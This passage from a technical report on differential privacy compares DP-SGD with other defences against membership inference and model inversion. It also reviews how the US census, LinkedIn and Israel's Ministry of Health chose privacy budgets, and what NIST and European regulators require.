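- HAMP, the method introduced in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones in the same order. The attack ignored the scores and checked only whether the model classified 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image correctly.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set floor. Images with wrong labels served as canaries.
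- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model on their predictions, taking the prediction for each image only from models that never saw it. That protects an image on its own, but a near-copy elsewhere in the data can carry a wrong label into the final model. The canaries were therefore mislabelled images with duplicates.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images, labelled by a first model that saw the real ones. The canaries again had wrong labels.
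- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, so wrong labels make poor canaries. Aerni and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet and tested how similarly the network represented two altered copies of the same picture. They tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for standard LiRA on ordinary images and then for the adapted attack on canaries.

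| Training method | Accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon about 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon about 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
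| DP-SGD, epsilon about 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five defences. At 91%, it leaked far less than data-free distillation and SELENA, though both were slightly more accurate. Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five on ordinary images but was the second worst on canaries.

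DP-SGD lost its advantage when Aerni and colleagues pushed its accuracy towards 92%. It then leaked more than SELENA, which was also more accurate. They doubt that any method can protect the most unusual images at this accuracy without public data, because a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

Epsilons of 180 million and 1.1 billion are equally meaningless as guarantees, but the share of canaries found was 9.5% at the first and 63.2% at the second. The two models used the same clipping limit, batch size and learning rate, so clipping alone does not explain why the first model leaked less. The second model had half the noise, but it also trained for 25 passes over the training data instead of 16. Aerni and colleagues did not test these two changes separately or try clipping without noise.

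Even 9.5% is a serious leak for the people concerned. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 99% of the attacker's accusations would be correct. The result for DP-SGD may also understate its leakage. Aerni and colleagues exploited the unusual structure of three of the five defences, but they attacked DP-SGD with standard LiRA and three kinds of canary because they knew of no better attack on a finished model. On the other hand, Modi and colleagues note that existing audits have targeted DP-SGD almost exclusively, so it has had more scrutiny than its rivals. Their filtered DP-SGD also shows that developers can add an unproven defence to DP-SGD without raising the proved epsilon.

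### Ordinary techniques against overfitting

Three years earlier, Liu and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 25,000 CIFAR-100 images and saved the model after each of 15 passes. This let them compare DP-SGD with early stopping, which ends training before the model starts to memorise. They tried noise multipliers from 0 to 0.05, and the noisy runs had epsilons between about 7,000 and 186,000. For nearly every noisy model, a model trained with clipping, no noise and fewer passes was at least as accurate and at least as private. The best setting for DP-SGD was therefore to add no noise, which makes epsilon infinite.

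Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, did better still once the researchers added clipping. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD with an epsilon of 3 reached about 86% accuracy, and the attacks did no better than guessing. The researchers again preferred SAM. But for a Gaussian mechanism, an epsilon of 3 limits every attack, including future ones, to a balanced accuracy of about 64%, and SAM offers no comparable guarantee.

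The study passes part of the later test because it compares whole curves of privacy and accuracy instead of one weak DP-SGD model, but its attacks do not pass. One is a simple loss threshold, which does badly at low false positive rates. The other trains a neural network on the outputs of a single shadow model. Neither accounts for how easy each record is, and Liu and colleagues scored both by their average error.

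They did look for exposed individuals by counting the images that the attack classified correctly in all ten repetitions, and found more such members with DP-SGD than with SAM. This count is a poor measure of exposure. The paper describes a single split into members and non-members, so an easy training image would have a low loss in every repetition and count as exposed, even if the model would have done just as well on it without training on it.

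Better attacks might still confirm the finding, since a model that stops early has had less time to memorise unusual records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that regularisation and data augmentation can substantially reduce attack success, especially when combined, and that fine-tuning a pre-trained model also helps. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also report a better trade-off from such techniques than from differential privacy. But the closest evidence from a strong attack suggests otherwise. RelaxLoss, which much like early stopping keeps the training loss from getting too low, protected ordinary images well, but attackers found 74% of the canaries. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Aerni and colleagues ran an adapted attack on unusual records against both early stopping and DP-SGD.

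### Is membership inference a real threat?

All these comparisons assume that an attacker who detects membership does harm. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt it. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set four conditions for the attacks themselves:

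- The target model does not overfit, meaning that its training accuracy is at most 10 points above its test accuracy. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 10 met this condition.
- The model is good enough for somebody to deploy, with accuracy within 5% of the best published result. Of 50 combinations, 12 met it.
- At least 95% of the attacker's accusations are correct when only 10% of the tested people are members. Of all 61 combinations, 16 met it.
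- The attack is affordable, which rules out most that need two or more extra models. Of the 13 attacks, 8 were too expensive.

No attack met all four conditions, of which the third is the most useful. On shopping records, LiRA correctly identified 4.1% of members and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. Nearly 98% of the people it flagged were therefore members when half of those tested were members, and this falls to 82% when only 10% are.

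Jebreel and colleagues also describe a "membership paradox". If the training data cover only part of a population, someone outside the data may share the attributes that the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover the whole population, the attacker learns nothing from membership. They conclude that developers should not give up accuracy to prevent membership inference attacks, particularly in healthcare, where losing even 1% could have serious consequences.

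The paradox holds when the attacker knows only a few common attributes, but it is weaker when the attacker has a whole record that no one else shares, such as a scan or a genome. If the model comes from a clinic for one disease, membership then reveals the diagnosis, even though the clinic treats only some of the people who have the disease. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing membership in such a dataset can violate privacy. They also require near certainty, but an insurer might act on an 82% chance that an applicant is ill.

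Failure to meet the other conditions reflects the limits of the published experiments more than those of the attacks. No attack met all four partly because few researchers had tested a model that generalises well and performs competitively. A competitive CIFAR-10 model needs about 94.5% accuracy, which would exclude even the undefended model of Aerni and colleagues. The overfitting condition concerns a model's average behaviour, while the leaks that matter most may involve a handful of unusual people. The resources an attack requires matter less to a developer, who can use a demanding attack to find out what a model has memorised even if an outsider could not run it.

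Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt individual accusations. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, they fine-tuned a language model on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set LiRA's threshold for an FPR of 1% using models that had not trained on any version of an article. When a model had trained on another version but not on the article itself, the attack still labelled the article a member 99.7% of the time. This error matters a great deal in a copyright case about one exact text. For privacy, its importance depends on whose record the near-copy is. If a hospital trained on a different scan of the same patient, the accusation is technically wrong, but the attacker has still learned that the patient was in the data.

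### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs a typical example of what a model has learned to recognise. If a face classifier has one class per person, the attacker can submit an artificial image, alter it slightly to see when the predicted name changes, and gradually move towards an image that the model firmly identifies as the target. This requires only the predicted labels.

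In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an attack on a classifier of 1,000 celebrities and used a second face classifier to judge the reconstructions. They compared DP-SGD models, trained with epsilons from 3.25 million to 115 million, with their own defence, which adds random noise to several copies of each query and returns the most common prediction.

| Defence | Accuracy | Successful reconstructions |
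|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon 115 million | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Voting over noisy copies, less noise | 98.4% | 21% |
| Voting over noisy copies, more noise | 95.0% | 17% |

DP-SGD reduced model inversion somewhat, but the attack still worked whenever the model was accurate enough for a developer to accept. Jin and colleagues explain that DP-SGD limits how much the model memorises about each training record, whereas this attack uses how predictions change with the input. A smaller epsilon would not fully solve the problem, because the guarantee covers one photograph and the model learns a face from many photographs of the same person. A strong guarantee for the whole person would defeat the classifier's purpose by stopping it from recognising them.

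The comparison probably makes the voting defence look better than it is. Jin and colleagues used a basic version of DP-SGD with small batches, without the techniques that Aerni and colleagues used to raise its accuracy. They also ran the attack with its recommended settings, without adapting it to the voting. HAMP, which also disguises a model's outputs, looked much safer before Aerni and colleagues adapted their attack to it. Voting also works only while the developer runs the model as a service, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the voting.

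Gradient inversion is a different attack, which reconstructs training images from the gradients exchanged during federated learning. DP-SGD acts directly on those gradients. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, cites an experiment in which DP-SGD made the reconstructions much worse but did not eliminate the leak. Most studies in the review tested only a few kinds of attack, usually membership inference, and few varied epsilon, so there is little evidence about how much a large epsilon helps against other attacks.

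## Who accepts measured privacy when deciding on a release?

A committee, a company's privacy team or a ministry's lawyers usually make the final decision to publish a model or a table, and in Europe a data protection authority may review it later. Public records show, at least in part, how the owners of three releases set epsilon. For two of them, the US census and LinkedIn's post analytics, the owners used the results of an attack.

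### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 tables mainly by swapping some records between areas. An attacker who has enough published counts can search for a list of individual people that would produce them all, then match that list to named records from another source. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reports in *Consistency of Data Products* that successful attacks of this kind convinced the Bureau that its older methods would not be adequate for 2020. Ted reports that the attack influenced both the decision to use differential privacy and the choice of privacy parameters.

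The public record of how the Census Bureau chose its epsilon is mostly about accuracy. In the Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), officials linked the choice to Title 13, the law that requires the Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. They raised epsilon twice over the next two years.

| Release | Persons | Housing units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four test releases, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
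| Test release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The April values followed more than 600 experimental runs (Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). When it announced the final setting, the Census Bureau (2021) said that data users wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, small towns, tribal areas and housing occupancy. Some had also asked for almost perfect accuracy in every census block, but the Bureau refused because this would have made the protection unworkable. Raising ε from 12.2 to 19.61 multiplies e^ε by about 1,650.

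The total epsilon of 19.61 covers only the data that states use to redraw electoral districts. The announcement omits the privacy unit and delta. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gives the unit as one person and the privacy loss as a rho of 2.63, where neighbouring datasets differ in one person's record. If the noise behaves like a single Gaussian mechanism, this rho corresponds to a mu of about 2.3. An attacker choosing between two equally likely versions of somebody's record could then be right at most 87% of the time, which is a much stronger limit than an epsilon of 19.61 suggests.

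The Bureau later published other tables from the same census, each with its own budget. The six rho values on Ted's list add up to about 55. If a person's answers affected all six releases to the full extent, mu would be about 10.5, and the combined guarantee would not usefully limit an attacker.

News Center Maine quoted Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, as saying that the final epsilon was too high to offer much privacy. Ruggles had earlier criticised test versions as inaccurate. Alabama sued to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data, arguing that it would make the numbers wrong. In the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert panel called confidentiality an important aim of census tables but said it does not override the public's need for useful data.

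The attack showed that the 2010 method was weak, but not that an epsilon of 19.61 gives enough privacy. The June 2021 announcement reports no attack on tables made with that setting. Ted writes that the attack helped to set the parameters but gives no success rate.

### LinkedIn's post analytics

LinkedIn shows members a summary of who viewed each of their posts, including the viewers' most common job titles and employers. Its privacy team wondered whether a post's author could identify the viewers by watching these summaries change and comparing them with members' profiles. For example, if the counts for one employer and one job title both rise by one, the author can search for members who match both.

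The team had never seen anyone run this attack, but they tried it and found that a small amount of demographic information was enough to identify about 9% of viewers. According to *Getting Practical*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, the result led LinkedIn to build PEDAL, which adds noise to the viewing data before the analytics service receives them. Ted adds that LinkedIn used an attack to choose the privacy parameters.

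This is a more direct use of measurement than the census made, because the attack targeted the product itself and matched what an ordinary author could do. But the 9% figure is for the service without noise. AdExchanger does not report how many viewers the same attack could identify once noise was added, so readers cannot judge how much protection the noise gave.

The epsilon is uncertain too. Ted's list gives it as "in the hundreds" with no privacy unit, but the same sentence appears in the entry for an unrelated Google system, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, the guarantee is very weak, and the case for the system's privacy depends on test results that LinkedIn would have to publish. A different LinkedIn service, which answers marketers' questions about their audiences, has a documented limit. Each answer uses an epsilon of 0.15, and a monthly cap limits the total for one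 analyst to 34.9 per user.

### Israel's registry of live births

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a synthetic table of 165,915 births from 2014, with six columns, including the mother's age and the baby's weight. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed it with the ministry. The privacy guarantee covers one birth, with an epsilon of 9.98 and a delta of zero. The table leaves out twins and other multiple births, but a mother who gave birth twice that year has a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of about 20.

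The ministry wanted proof that the table was accurate, and checking accuracy against the real records also uses up privacy budget. The program therefore worked in a loop:

1. It picked a configuration at random, such as a particular way of grouping the ages.
2. It trained PrivBayes, one of the synthesisers in the earlier attack experiments, with an epsilon of 4.
3. It generated a table and tested it with noisy accuracy checks, which used an epsilon of 0.99.
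4. If the table failed any check, the program started again.

Ordinary accounting would add up the privacy loss from every attempt. Hod and Canetti used a selection method whose total privacy loss is twice that of one attempt, however many the program makes, so the total is 2 × (4 + 0.99), or 9.98. To find configurations that were likely to pass, they first ran tests on public US birth records.

In the rehearsals, an epsilon of 1 or less did not produce good enough data, so they looked for the smallest epsilon that did. They set a ceiling of 10 because this was in the middle of the range that other organisations had used. They acknowledge that a factor of e^10 gives only a very weak theoretical guarantee, but cite studies in which mechanisms with a similar epsilon resisted realistic attackers. They also published only the table and kept the trained synthesiser private, which gives an attacker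 less information.

So the ministry had accuracy measurements for this table, but its confidence that the table would resist attack came from other people's experiments on other data. The largest error in the checked tables of counts was below 0.5% of all births, and the ministry would have accepted 1%. Earlier audits of PrivBayes are a reason for caution about resistance to attack, since they found that some versions leaked through programming mistakes. According to Ted's list, though, the Israeli team fixed vulnerabilities in the open-source libraries it used.

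Past releases are a poor guide to choosing epsilon because their privacy units differ so much. For example, Apple's list of suggested words has an epsilon of 16 for one day of one user's activity, while a human trafficking dataset that Microsoft helped publish has an epsilon of 12 for each victim. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies use a wider range of epsilons than academic researchers and disclose too little about their parameters.

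Officials at the ministry also had requirements that neither a proof nor an attack would satisfy. They would not publish any unique row, even an artificial one, so the program altered the finished table until every combination of values appeared several times. Hod and Canetti call this *face privacy*, meaning that the data must look private to the people in them. At first the officials rejected synthetic data, partly because the public might think the government was hiding the real figures. They agreed once Hod and Canetti added a check that most synthetic rows could be paired with a similar real row, using each real row only once. Many companies use distance tests and treat that kind of similarity as a warning sign.

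### What NIST recommends

The main American guidance is voluntary and comes from NIST. In the draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) describe an epsilon of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. They consider the protection less clear between 1 and 20, where many real deployments fall, and list large values among their "privacy hazards". They cite experiments in which the larger values in this range did not always protect people, but add that such values may still be meaningful in some situations.

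Near and Darais advise people evaluating proven guarantees to look beyond epsilon. They arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with epsilon and the privacy unit at the top. Below these are the correctness of the algorithm and software, then security, access to the raw data and the assumptions about the attacker. A weakness lower down can undermine everything above it, so an evaluator should examine every layer. They treat attack experiments as a help in interpreting epsilon, not a substitute for it. They also hope for a future standard and a certification process, because people without technical training cannot be expected to check such claims.

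Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version in March, with wording that NIST describes as more precise. One of them, Gary Howarth, said at the time that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". NIST has also organised attack exercises on genomic models and synthetic census tables for research, not to approve releases.

### What European and UK regulators require

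Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Information is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it using the means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. Near and Darais note that people sometimes use "anonymization" to mean removing names and similar details, but that the GDPR defines the word differently.

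The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

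The Board treats the three kinds of evidence as follows:

- **Proved bounds.** Differential privacy is one of several training choices that count in a developer's favour. The Board sets no maximum epsilon.
- **Attack tests.** Developers should test against current attacks, including membership and attribute inference, reconstruction, model inversion and the repetition of training data.
- **Documentation.** Developers should record who tested the model, when and how, and what they found. If the records do not show that the protection works, a regulator can conclude that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

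The UK has a similar legal test. In its March 2025 anonymisation guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and has access to public sources. This attacker is much weaker than the one in a canary audit, who may choose the training records, or the one in LiRA, who already has the target's record and can train many models.

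In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. The answer depends largely on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. A developer who shares a model with one hospital under contract may therefore have an easier case than one who publishes it for anyone to download.

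Experts from six privacy and health regulators, including those of Italy and the UK, commented on the background report on synthetic data by Pilgram and colleagues, though not on behalf of their agencies.

### A legal likelihood and a worst-case bound

Differential privacy limits how much a release can improve an attacker's guess, however much knowledge and computing power the attacker has. The legal test concerns how likely a realistic person is to succeed. A bound may therefore be too weak for one purpose and more than sufficient for another.

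For example, under the earlier limits for a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 8, an attacker has at most a 0.0008% chance of guessing a random nine-digit number in a customer's record. A regulator might accept that risk as negligible without seeing any attack. But an attacker who already has the record can be right about membership 80% of the time. Whether that is legally acceptable depends on facts that epsilon does not include, such as who could have the record and what membership would reveal.

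A small epsilon does not settle the legal question either. The guarantee may apply to each message individually rather than to all of a customer's messages together, and it does not cover personal data that the developer puts into the model's prompts after training.

Attack tests come closer to the legal question, because an evaluator can give the attacker the access and resources a real one would have. They also account for restrictions that the proof ignores. Israel withheld the synthesiser, which does not change the epsilon but reduces the means an attacker is likely to have. Such restrictions can matter, since the MST audit by Annamalai and colleagues detected a leak only when the attacker could see the noisy counts inside the model.

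A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If a realistic attacker identifies 9% of viewers, as in LinkedIn's test, it is hard to argue that identification is unlikely. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work on the people tested. If it fails on all 300 randomly chosen people, its true success rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, which would be 10,000 people in a training set of a million. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failures in a row.

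A failed attack is more convincing evidence of privacy if the same attack succeeds on a version of the model trained without protection. Otherwise, the regulator cannot tell whether the model is private or the attack is poor. The language-model tests by Noor and colleagues included this comparison, so they show that private training stopped the attack, but not whether it would stop a better one.

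The result can also go out of date. The GDPR test takes account of technological developments, and attacks improve. Early audits of MST at an epsilon of 1 found no measurable leak from the finished table, but in 2026 Ganev and colleagues used a better attack and measured a leak close to the proved limit. A company that runs its model as an online service can repeat its tests when attacks improve, and change or withdraw the model. For a table or model weights that people have already downloaded, only the proved bound still holds.
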